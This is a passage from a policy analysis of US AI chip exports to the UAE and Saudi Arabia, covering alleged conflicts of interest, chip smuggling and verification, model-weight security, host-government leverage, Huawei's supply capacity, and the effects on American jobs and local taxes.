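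The families had a second financial link to Tahnoun. Shortly before the chip agreement in May 2025, MGX, an Emirati investment firm he also chaired, announced it would use a World Liberty digital token to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*, called this "a major boon" for World Liberty.

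Democrats in Congress alleged that the money had bought favourable policy. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement "corruption, plain and simple" and asked officials, including Witkoff, to testify. Before the Journal's report, *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), a partisan staff analysis by House Oversight Democrats, had already accused Trump of accepting "digital kickbacks" from foreign interests through his cryptocurrency businesses.

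The White House denied any connection between the investment and the chips. Its counsel, David Warrington, said Trump "has no involvement in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities", and that Witkoff took no part in official matters that could affect his financial interests. A spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said Trump's assets were in a trust that his children managed and "there are no conflicts of interest". Wachsman said neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the sale, and called any link to the chip decision "100% false".

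The evidence for a conflict of interest is clearer than the evidence for a bribe. An official has a conflict when a decision could affect his own finances, whether or not the money influences him. Trump still has a financial interest in the assets he placed in a trust controlled by his children, because he benefits from them. A blind trust would normally have an independent trustee. His 2025 disclosure forms listed $57.3 million of income from World Liberty's token sales. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to Witkoff, Witkoff had not negotiated over G42 but had received briefings on the talks.

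No public document shows that Tahnoun received chips in exchange for the investment. The administration had policy reasons for the deal that it also applied to Saudi Arabia, and HUMAIN received as many chips as G42. The six-month delay and the small first licence also make a direct exchange less likely. But the investment could have influenced the decision to reverse Biden's policy without controlling each later licence, and because it was secret, Congress could not examine the connection when Trump announced the agreement. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen said Trump might have made the same decision anyway, "but we've got no way to know that".

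Senate Democrats renewed the allegation in June 2026. In October, a shareholder in Circle, another cryptocurrency company, sued Trump and World Liberty, alleging that they violated the Constitution by profiting from more than $2 billion in deals linked to the UAE (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). World Liberty replied that it follows all US laws. In November, Trump confirmed in a CBS interview that he co-owned the company but said "I know nothing" about the Emirati investment (Oh, 2026, *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*).

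## National-security arguments for and against the Gulf agreements

Trump's advisers argued that the United States could keep control of chips it sold to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and that refusing to sell would push both countries towards Chinese suppliers. Critics doubted both claims. They worried about stolen chips and models, and about the power a foreign government would gain over the clusters on its soil.

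### Diversion of hardware

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, thought diversion was easy to solve. In May 2025 he wrote that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would deal with it (The National, *Trump AI diplomacy*). A Biden official had used the same phrase about G42 a year earlier. In June 2025 Sacks told an Amazon conference that AI chips sit in eight-foot, two-ton server racks and "don't walk out doors" (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*).

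Missing chips would be fairly easy to detect in a finished cluster. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so the 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy would fill about 490 racks. An inspector who spent a minute on each rack could check them all in a little over eight hours. Each rack also draws about 140 kilowatts, so removing many racks would noticeably reduce the site's electricity use.

But smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them, by ordering servers for one destination and sending them to another. Some AI hardware is also much smaller than a two-ton rack, and Brookings notes that a single H100 or H200 is portable enough to smuggle.

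Several estimates suggest that large numbers of AI chips have been smuggled to China. CNAS (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates the total through 2025 at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, with 90 per cent confidence. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. These estimates contradict a claim that was hard to defend even when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made it in May 2025. He said there was "no evidence" of his company's AI chips being smuggled to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

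Epoch AI's median estimates depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected, so the lower end of its range is more reliable. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, although some of the indictments may fail in court.

Trade records also suggest a large flow of smuggled servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records rarely match exactly, but smuggling could explain a gap this large. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified only 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures.

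A prosecution in December 2026 raised a more direct problem for Sacks's argument. The US Justice Department charged a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Sam Shao, in an existing case involving employees of the American server maker Super Micro. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the real customers were in China or at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that denies wrongdoing. The group allegedly passed US inspections by showing replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. The Jerusalem Post's *US accuses Chinese businessman of diverting Nvidia chips to China via Megaspeed* puts the value of the scheme at $2.5 billion.

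If the allegation is true, inspectors need to count the racks and also check that the machines work, for example by running a test program or comparing the site's electricity use with what the servers should draw.

The diversion routes in these cases run mostly through South-East Asia. Chips would be harder to divert from a campus in Abu Dhabi with American tenants than from a reseller's warehouse, since Microsoft or Oracle would notice if servers it was using went missing. The chips that G42 and HUMAIN own and run themselves are a bigger concern, because the company counting the chips could also divert them.

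The US government would then have to check that count. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained" and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible for the agency. Mollman (2026) reports in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that senators from both parties want to know why the Commerce Department took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" in the department. A White House official replied that Trump had complete confidence in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who is due to testify on 17 December. "Trust but verify" is a reasonable policy if the verifying agency has enough staff and acts on what they find, but there is good reason to doubt both.

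### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Software could do part of the inspectors' work by estimating how far a chip is from a known place. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key so that another machine cannot answer for it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that arrives within one millisecond must have come from a chip no more than 150 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is.

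The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a server, says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. That is accurate enough to distinguish the UAE from China. A chip in Beijing, nearly 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would take about 40 milliseconds to answer a server in the Gulf. Replica servers would fail the test because they would have no chip to sign the reply. But the test cannot show which building a chip is in or who is using it, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Abu Dhabi.

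Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The bill would have required chipmakers such as Nvidia to include location technology in their products before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

Later drafts gave the Commerce Department more choice. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version in June 2026 that set these deadlines, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

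- 210 days for a report to Congress on suitable methods;
- 270 days for proposed regulations;
- one year for a final rule requiring exported chips to have some means of detecting illegal diversion.

The permitted methods include location checks, periodic inspections, and a reliable company's statement that it can account for every chip. The department could vary its requirements by region and company, so it might accept Microsoft's statement about a site in Abu Dhabi but require location checks from G42. It could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware. The department's report could recommend looser export rules for chips with these protections, which would give Gulf buyers a reason to accept the protections.

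The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says the tool's data could indicate which country a chip is in. The claim that tracking is infeasible looks weak, though a tool for honest customers does not have to withstand an owner who is trying to cheat.

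Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill makes inspections optional and only "periodic", which could give owners time to hide evidence before a visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Random visits would be better, though they would still miss replica servers left permanently in place unless inspectors tested the machines.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 9 December 2026 The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the Act and two other export-control bills in its final version of the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill but expected to within days. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop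 a similar measure from that year's defence bill. Even if the Act becomes law this month, its requirements may not apply until the end of 2027.

### Theft of model weights

A thief can steal a model without moving any hardware. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transmit it in less than 14 minutes.

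Brookings expects foreign intelligence services, criminals and insiders to target large overseas clusters. It also warns of sabotage and covert access, through which an intruder could manipulate a model that others rely on. At an overseas site, local staff, local contractors and the host government might also help a thief.

Model weights are also at risk in the United States, since hackers can attack a data centre in Virginia from anywhere. The relevant question is how much easier theft would be in Abu Dhabi. American companies already run finished models in many countries, and each site needs a copy of the weights. A company can limit the damage from a theft by sending only older or smaller models abroad, but a site built to train the most advanced models has to hold the most valuable weights.

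The Diffusion Rule's security standards for approved data centres would have stopped many intruders, but they were not designed mainly to guard against the data centres' owners. In Abu Dhabi the owner is G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

A site that holds the best American models should stay secure even if its owner helps someone try to steal them. This would require keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chips, leaving the encryption keys with the American tenant, and limiting how fast data can leave the site. The data limit works because answers to users are tiny compared with the model. At one megabyte a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days. A large site with many users would need a higher limit, which would provide less protection.

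Chavez reports that Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" in G42's data centres, which would isolate the chips and weights physically and in software. That is the right approach, but Microsoft has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge it. HUMAIN plans to run its own Nvidia clusters without an American operator, so the simplest protection is for American companies to keep their best weights off those clusters.

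### The host government's power over a cluster

The host government's legal power over a data centre is a risk even among close allies, whose laws don't always match American interests, as Brookings points out. Microsoft reduced this risk by agreeing with G42 to settle disputes in London, but Chavez finds that the agreement seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other AI projects. Arbitration is also slow, and a financial penalty cannot recover copied model weights.

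The more serious concern is that the United States could come to depend on the host governments. If American companies put a large share of their computing in the Gulf, they could not move it quickly, and a host government could threaten to restrict it during a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares this to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, but expects AI clusters to be less concentrated. The United States might also have to help defend the sites against attacks like the one in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the region.

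Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes the agreements as a reversal of the usual relationship. For two decades the Gulf states had invested in American technology, and now they were also hosting the infrastructure. A company can usually find a new investor if one pulls out, but a gigawatt of computing is much harder to replace if someone cuts off its power.

Supporters of the agreements can reply that the United States has leverage too. It controls the supply of new chips, and Nvidia controls much of the software and support. A host that seized a cluster would lose access to the next generation of chips, and the ones it seized would be out of date in a few years. It would also scare off other American investors. These are strong reasons for the UAE not to seize a cluster in ordinary times, but they would matter less in a war or a succession crisis, when a government might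 put short-term needs ahead of long-term interests.

Four fifths of the chips would reportedly go to American companies. This limits how much computing power the UAE would control in normal conditions, which answers the objection Biden officials reportedly had to G42's request in 2024. But it also means that most of the computing power lost in a dispute would be American. A smaller campus would reduce both risks.

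Another concern is how the Gulf governments might use their own chips. In May 2025, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer and seven other Democrats asked the administration for guardrails on human rights and on the transfer of technology to Russia and China, The National reported. HUMAIN's planned cluster is meant partly to train models for government use, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE is a democracy.

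Limits on chip numbers would do little to prevent AI surveillance. Searching messages or camera footage takes far fewer chips than training a leading model, and a government could do a lot of it with the chips it already has. Conditions on use, like the Diffusion Rule's ban on supporting human rights abuses, address the problem more directly, but enforcing them requires someone to see what the owner is computing. The number of chips matters more to the worry that an authoritarian state could train a leading model of its own and use it without restrictions set by an American developer.

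### What is known about ties to China

Public evidence is clearer about G42's past than its present. Besides removing its Huawei equipment and parting with its Chinese investments, the company promised to check business partners against US government lists of restricted companies and people.

Chavez describes these as voluntary steps that went beyond G42's agreement with Microsoft. If so, Microsoft could not take G42 to arbitration for reversing them. The US government could still respond through export licences, so G42 had a strong reason to keep its promises as long as it needed those licences.

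American officials' suspicions in 2025 rested largely on that history and on Huawei's continued business elsewhere in the UAE. G42 is not a defendant in the December 2026 smuggling case, but this doesn't clear the company, since evidence about Chinese access could be classified. The public record supports the claim that G42 once bought Huawei equipment, but not the very different claim that it passed American technology to China.

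The UAE as a whole still works with both the United States and China. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told The National that the Emiratis had "reserved their highest tier tech partnerships for US partners", while Chinese technology companies remained interested in the region and had strong products to offer. Working with both is what one would expect of a small, rich state that trades widely, though a hawk could read it as divided loyalty. It suggests that Washington should write its conditions for particular sites and companies instead of waiting for the UAE to break with China.

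HUMAIN is too new to have a long history with Huawei. Any American limits on its dealings with China are probably in the unpublished conditions of its export licence.

### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money, land and energy, and intend to build large clusters. Supporters of selling to them argue that if the United States refuses, they have good reason to buy elsewhere. A cluster of Huawei chips would have no American operator or inspectors, and Washington could not threaten to withhold the next shipment. China would gain influence and revenue, and would show other countries that they don't need Nvidia.

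The argument is stronger over a longer period because engineers who learn Nvidia's software and build systems around it will find it expensive to switch. A sale today could therefore keep a customer for many years. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's AI adviser, said the partnerships would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region". Chavez also thinks the United States may have limited time to form such partnerships, because China's chips and cloud companies are improving quickly.

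In 2025, though, Huawei could not have supplied the Gulf on a scale close to the American offer. US officials estimated that it could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000, that the chips tended to have many defects, and that a number of Chinese developers were competing for them. Analysts generally compare Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, with the H100. The table assumes that every Huawei chip is as good as an H100, which favors Huawei, and converts the Gulf figures using TPP.

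| Chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2025 output, US officials' upper estimate | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Huawei's reported 2025 target | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| November 2025 authorisations for G42 and HUMAIN together | 70,000 GB300s | 239,000 |
| G42's yearly share in the reported draft | 100,000 GB300s | 342,000 |
| The UAE's yearly total in the reported draft | 500,000 GB300s | 1.7 million |

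Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the two authorisations of November 2025 covered more computing power than Huawei's estimated output for the year. TPP overstates the GB300's performance because the chip's high rating comes from 4-bit arithmetic, but even at the B200's lower rating, the 70,000 chips would equal about 160,000 H100s, or 80 per cent of Huawei's output. To match the full Emirati draft, Huawei would have needed to make more than eight times as many chips as US officials expected and send all of them to the UAE.

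Chinese companies also wanted Huawei's chips. They were buying smuggled Nvidia chips in large numbers, which they would have had little reason to do if Huawei could meet their needs. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* points out that each chip China sent to the Gulf would have left one fewer for its own developers. By this reasoning, a large Huawei sale to Abu Dhabi would have slowed China's AI companies in the short term, which was already a goal of American policy.

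China might still export a small number of chips as a showcase. A few thousand in Riyadh would hardly affect Chinese developers and could be a diplomatic success. But they would not replace the clusters that G42 and HUMAIN wanted, and the BIS guidance of May 2025 on the legal risks of using Chinese chips would have made any buyer hesitate.

When Trump's advisers changed the policy, they were relying on a forecast that buyers refused by the United States could turn to Huawei, which was improving its chips but had not yet exported any. A written offer from Huawei to a Gulf or South-East Asian buyer, with a price, a quantity and a delivery date, would be much better evidence. The forecast may prove correct as Chinese production grows, and the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what Huawei will be able to sell in 2028. But they suggest that the United States had time in 2025 to negotiate stricter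 terms without losing the customer.

The choice was about how many chips to sell, who would own them and under what conditions, although supporters tend to treat it as a choice between selling and refusing. The Biden administration had already let Microsoft send advanced chips to the UAE under strict conditions, and the Diffusion Rule would have allowed many more. A threat to buy from Huawei is a good reason to make some offer, but a much weaker reason to offer 500,000 chips a year, especially when Huawei would have to give up most of its production to match the performance of even a tenth of that number.

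Market share is also limited as a goal. *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* gives much more weight to who can use the chips than to who sells them. Chavez, who is more favourable to the partnerships, warns that without good oversight they could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". The promised oversight became harder to rely on in July 2026, when BIS stopped requiring licences for favoured Emirati buyers.

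### Facts and tolerance for risk

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Location checks would show how many chips leave the Gulf, but not who uses the ones that stay. Inspectors can look for Huawei equipment in G42's data centres, and security teams can try to steal a dummy model from a site before anyone installs a real one. Huawei's future output will also become known, but officials have to act before then.

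Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. If 1 per cent of the 500,000 chips a year in the Emirati draft ended up in China, the yearly loss would be 5,000 chips, equal to about 17,000 H100s, or less than 3 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Sacks could reasonably accept that small loss to keep the Gulf on American technology, while someone who expected the chips to go to the Chinese military could reasonably find it unacceptable. At a leak of 10 per cent, the yearly loss would equal about 171,000 H100s, and Sacks's position would be much harder to defend.

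Most people on both sides would probably call a seizure by the host government unlikely, but they disagree about how much computing power the United States should expose to such a disaster. No measurement can settle whether an authoritarian partner should have the means to train a leading model for its own purposes. An official who thinks it should not would have to oppose large Emirati-owned clusters even if G42 never lost a chip.

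## Economic and labour arguments about building clusters abroad

Critics also argued that the Gulf agreements would mean fewer jobs for Americans. In their view, the United States loses every data centre that is built abroad, which leaves less work for electricians, pipefitters and construction workers and less tax revenue for state and local governments. The New York Times article in the Oman Observer attributed this argument to "America First" critics of Trump's policy and gave lost jobs as one reason for the Biden administration's refusal in 2024.

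### Who objected

Democrats in Congress made the argument most openly. On 16 May 2025, a day after the Abu Dhabi announcement, *Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump's Middle East AI* (2025) predicted that data centres "that would otherwise be built in America" would go to the Middle East. Two days later Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, asked on television why the campus could not go to Pennsylvania or Ohio, and said it would create "a lot of jobs" there, according to IBTimes UK's *Khanna Criticises Trump-Backed AI Project to Open Data Center in Dubai* (2025). He called the campus a research centre, but engineers can train models on its chips from San Francisco.

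Senate Democrats (2025), including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to the Commerce and State Departments on 19 May that the Gulf agreements risked "offshoring American technology and jobs". They expected companies to move data centres to whichever country paid the most. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) reported the same worry in Washington, since subsidies could make building in the Gulf much cheaper.

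Among Republicans, the objection came mainly from "America First" critics whom the Times did not name, some apparently inside the administration. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised a related complaint that American companies were waiting for chips while foreign buyers received them.

No large trade union appears to have campaigned against the Gulf agreements. The closest statement came from Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, in a June 2026 interview with Semafor's Eleanor Mueller. Shuler wanted data centres to provide good union jobs and said "there's obviously always the threat of that being offshored". But she was talking about conditions for building in the United States, and she also rejected a moratorium on data centres.

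Construction unions worried much more about moratoriums on building data centres in the United States than about clusters in Abu Dhabi. In May 2026 the electricians' union, the IBEW, urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against such bans, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The nurses' union endorsed a moratorium, partly because hospitals were using AI to replace nurses' judgement. For many union members, AI itself is a greater threat to jobs than the location of its data centres.

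### Jobs at a 5-gigawatt campus

The best American comparison is the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs data centres for OpenAI. It had just over 1,000 construction workers in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). By September, more than 6,400 were on site every day, according to a fact sheet by Oracle (2025). In 2026, the trade publication Construction Owners reported about 6,000.

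If the site averaged 4,000 workers over two years, it took about 8,000 worker-years to build 1.2 gigawatts. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus would take about 33,000 worker-years, which means nearly 17,000 workers at a time if it were built in two years, or about 6,700 if it were built in five. Data Center Dynamics reports that in 2024 OpenAI showed the White House an estimate of 14,000 construction workers on average for a campus of that size.

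Sources disagree much more about permanent jobs. The developers of the Abilene campus guaranteed the city only 57 of them, with an average wage of $57,600. Later estimates are higher:

| Source | Site | Permanent jobs | Capacity | Scaled to 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction Owners | Abilene | About 300 | 1.2 GW | 1,250 |
| Data Center Dynamics, on OpenAI's plan | Hypothetical campus | 80 per 100 MW | 5 GW | 4,000 |
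| Oracle | Abilene and a nearby expansion | Nearly 1,700 | 1.8 GW | 4,700 |
| Oracle | Shackelford County, Texas | More than 1,600 | 1.4 GW | 5,700 |

Oracle may be counting contractors and power-plant staff whom the lower estimate leaves out. It also had a reason to give a high number, since it was promoting the sites to nearby communities. Microsoft's staffing in Texas is a reason for caution, since in early 2024 it employed 325 people across all its data centres there and expected to have 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. A reasonable range for a 5-gigawatt campus is 1,000 to 6,000 permanent jobs.

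Companies have advertised far larger totals by adding jobs outside the site. OpenAI estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas would create or support more than 44,000 jobs. If that includes the 14,000 construction workers and 4,000 permanent staff, the remaining 26,000 jobs would go to people such as suppliers and the shopkeepers who serve the workers. Some of those jobs would be new to Abilene but not to the United States, because the electricians who buy groceries there would otherwise buy them elsewhere in the country.

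The construction jobs are worth having, but they are few by national standards. NABTU, the building-trades federation, represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada, so OpenAI's 14,000 jobs would equal less than half a per cent of its membership. Losing such a campus would matter far more to a town with little other industry than to the national economy.

### What local governments would lose

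Tax revenue depends on the deal a company makes with its host governments. Abilene gave the Stargate developers an 85 per cent discount on property taxes for 20 years, and the surrounding county also agreed to a reduction.

OpenAI put the cost of a 5-gigawatt campus at $100 billion. That now looks low, because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) estimates $53 billion for 1.4 gigawatts, which scales to about $190 billion for 5. If the local property tax were 1 per cent a year on the full cost, the campus would owe $1 billion to $1.9 billion in its first year, or $150 million to $285 million with Abilene's discount. The bill would then fall as the chips lost value.

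Doña Ana County, New Mexico, got even less relative to the size of the investment. Oracle expects a Stargate campus there to bring up to $165 billion in private investment over its lifetime and to pay $360 million in place of taxes, or about 0.2 per cent of the investment. On the same terms, a 5-gigawatt campus would pay roughly $220 million to $410 million over its lifetime.

These estimates leave out sales tax revenue, which rose sharply in Abilene during construction. They also leave out the cost of the roads, schools and emergency services that a growing town needs. Local authorities could lose a meaningful sum if a campus went abroad, but they have been forgoing most of the property tax on such projects to attract them.

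### Would the campus otherwise be in the United States?

All of these figures assume that a campus in Abu Dhabi replaces an identical American one. Whether it does depends on whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer. If the United States has powered buildings waiting for chips, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for those buildings. If American companies have chips but no powered buildings to put them in, a foreign site gives them computing power sooner than they could get it at home.

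In May 2025 J. J. Kardwell, chief executive of the data-centre company Vultr, told the Times that no single American site had more than about 50 megawatts available that year, enough for 25,000 new Nvidia chips. The Gulf states could quickly build sites for 100,000 chips or more. He was probably describing space that a customer could rent ready-made, because the first phase of the site at Abilene, Texas, was already planned at 200 megawatts, and OpenAI began using it within a year of construction starting.

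Power was still a serious constraint. OpenAI (2024) cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that American data centres would need about 47 gigawatts of extra capacity through 2030. The Abu Dhabi campus would add about a tenth to that. Fortune (2026) reported that the existing grid could not supply AI sites, so developers were building near power plants. Others plan to generate electricity on site, including at Shackelford and Doña Ana, which are to use gas generators.

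By August 2026, Brookings had found that a grid connection could still take years in some parts of the United States, and that getting permits, equipment and skilled labour could cause further delays. But it ranked the country among the fastest in the world at getting power to new data centres. Developers who build private power plants avoid the grid queue, though they compete for a limited supply of gas turbines.

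Skilled workers are scarce too. Axios (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that over five years its projects would need the equivalent of 20 per cent of the country's existing electricians, mechanics and other construction tradespeople. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reported that unions were doubling their apprentice classes. Data centres accounted for at least half of the hours worked by members of the Washington-area electricians' local, and at least 40 per cent of those worked by members of building-trades unions around Columbus, Ohio. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200 and needed more.

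The labour objection is weaker while the construction boom lasts, because an electrician who misses out on one campus can find work on another. A further 5 gigawatts of American construction would have to compete for the same workers. The objection would become much stronger in a slump, when a cancelled project can leave workers unemployed.

Local opposition is the newest limit on building data centres in the United States. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, which the governor vetoed. By August 2026 several other states were considering one, and some counties already had one. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and the small number of permanent jobs. At some council meetings, only union representatives speak in favour of a project. Some places do want these campuses, as Khanna said, but fewer than in 2025.

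OpenAI and Oracle also kept expanding in the United States after they joined the Abu Dhabi project. They agreed on up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional American capacity in July 2025 and announced three new sites in September. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that their seven American sites would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, although only 0.3 gigawatts was operating in April 2026. They might have expanded more at home without the Gulf project, but they still had so much to build there that it is hard to see where they would have put another 5 gigawatts before the end of the decade.

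A cluster built abroad is more likely to displace an American one if it is used for training rather than inference. Inference benefits from being close to users, so a site in Ohio is a poor substitute for one in Abu Dhabi if the users are in India or East Africa. Training clusters, which are the most valuable, don't need to be near users, so one in the Gulf competes directly with American sites.

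Even if half the campus displaced American construction, probably an overestimate for the first few gigawatts, the United States would lose about 17,000 worker-years and 500 to 3,000 permanent jobs. These losses matter, but they are small compared with the security questions about who controls the chips.

Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, made a better version of the objection. He told the Times that building abroad was "taking the easy way out", and that the United States should speed up permits and improve its grid instead. If companies can always build in the Gulf, they have less reason to press for those reforms, and the same shortage will keep justifying more foreign campuses. Even ChinaTalk, which strongly opposed the agreements, called new power capacity the key barrier to American construction over the next five years.

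### Sales, customers and capital

Supporters of the agreements reply that American companies earn money from a foreign cluster in several ways, starting with chip sales. Fortune reports a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. At that price, the 500,000 chips a year in the Emirati draft would bring in $12.5 billion to $20 billion annually, not counting the rest of the server hardware.

How much revenue foreign sales add depends on whether chips are scarce. The Senate Democrats pointed out that Nvidia's newest chips were sold out until the end of 2025. If Nvidia could sell every chip it made, a sale to G42 replaced a sale to an American company and earned Nvidia little more. If supply was ample, the sale brought in new revenue but took no chips from American buyers. Both sides tended to overlook this. Supporters counted all the revenue as a gain, while critics said that American companies would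 lose the chips and that the country would lose the data centers to house them.

The second way American companies could make money is by running the chips. OpenAI estimated that a 5-gigawatt campus could earn $40 billion a year. If American companies operated four fifths of the Abu Dhabi campus and earned at the same rate, they would take in about $32 billion a year before paying rent to G42. The profits would go mostly to shareholders and software engineers in the United States. The electricians and pipefitters who built the campus would be in Abu Dhabi, so the United States could gain overall while the workers in the labour objection still lost.

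Gulf capital is the third part of the reply. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, argued that AI projects had grown too large for even the biggest technology companies to fund from their profits, and that smaller cloud companies had weak credit and paid high interest. They argued that sovereign wealth funds could lend more cheaply and take bigger risks. They also expected the Gulf states to spend tens of billions of dollars on American AI infrastructure, and thought total commitments could approach a trillion dollars.

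Before Trump's trip, the Gulf states were offering to invest $2 trillion in the United States, according to Semafor's *AI chips in focus ahead of Trump's visit to the Gulf* (2025). Senate Democrats said afterwards that he had secured a few hundred billion dollars, and that news reports suggested even that figure was heavily inflated. Such pledges often combine new money with contracts that companies had already signed, so the headline total is almost useless as a measure of what the United States gained.

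### Did matching investment add anything?

The United Arab Emirates' promise to match its data centres with American ones was the most direct answer to the labour objection. The promise creates jobs only if the money pays for projects that would not otherwise have gone ahead, and there is little public evidence that it paid for such projects.

Several of the best-known Emirati projects predate the promise. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, was one of Stargate's initial backers in January 2025, according to Built In's *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout*. The agreement came four months later. Patel and colleagues reported that by then G42 was running a 10-megawatt data centre in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York that could pass 200 megawatts in 2026.

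Those two sites could nearly have satisfied the condition for G42's first licence. The 35,000 chips it covered needed about 100 megawatts in the UAE, and G42 already had 80 megawatts in the United States, with plans for more than twice that. The published terms didn't prevent G42 from counting those sites. The largest Saudi pledge for data centres, $20 billion from the developer DataVolt, doesn't support the argument either, because Saudi Arabia had no published matching requirement.

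The investment condition at least made the UAE choose projects and commit money to them sooner, because the Commerce Department held back the first licences in 2025 until the UAE had produced concrete investment plans. Some of those projects may have been new, but outsiders cannot tell which ones because neither government has published a list matching American sites to Emirati licences.

A good way to test whether Emirati investment made a difference to an American project would be to check when the project first had land, power and financing. A campus that had all three before the UAE invested would almost certainly have gone ahead with another lender. Emirati money is most likely to have made a difference for smaller cloud companies, because a single rise in interest rates can end one of their projects, according to Patel and colleagues. Microsoft and Amazon can borrow easily, so a Gulf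 investor in one of their sites mainly replaces another investor.

Matching is also hard to reconcile with the main reason for building in the Gulf. Supporters say that the United States lacks the power and workers for all the data centres the world needs. If so, an Emirati-funded campus in Texas competes with other American campuses for the same turbines and electricians, and mostly changes who owns the data centres that get built. If Texas does have spare power, the case for building in Abu Dhabi is weaker.

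The condition would do more good if it required the UAE to pay for new power plants, transmission lines and apprenticeships. These are scarce, and more of them would let American companies build more, whoever owned the data centres. Google's $10 million grant to a union-backed training programme, for example, is meant to expand the supply of new electricians by 70 per cent. Similar grants would be tiny beside the cost of a $100 billion campus, and officials could easily make them a term of each licence.

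### American chip buyers and the GAIN AI Act

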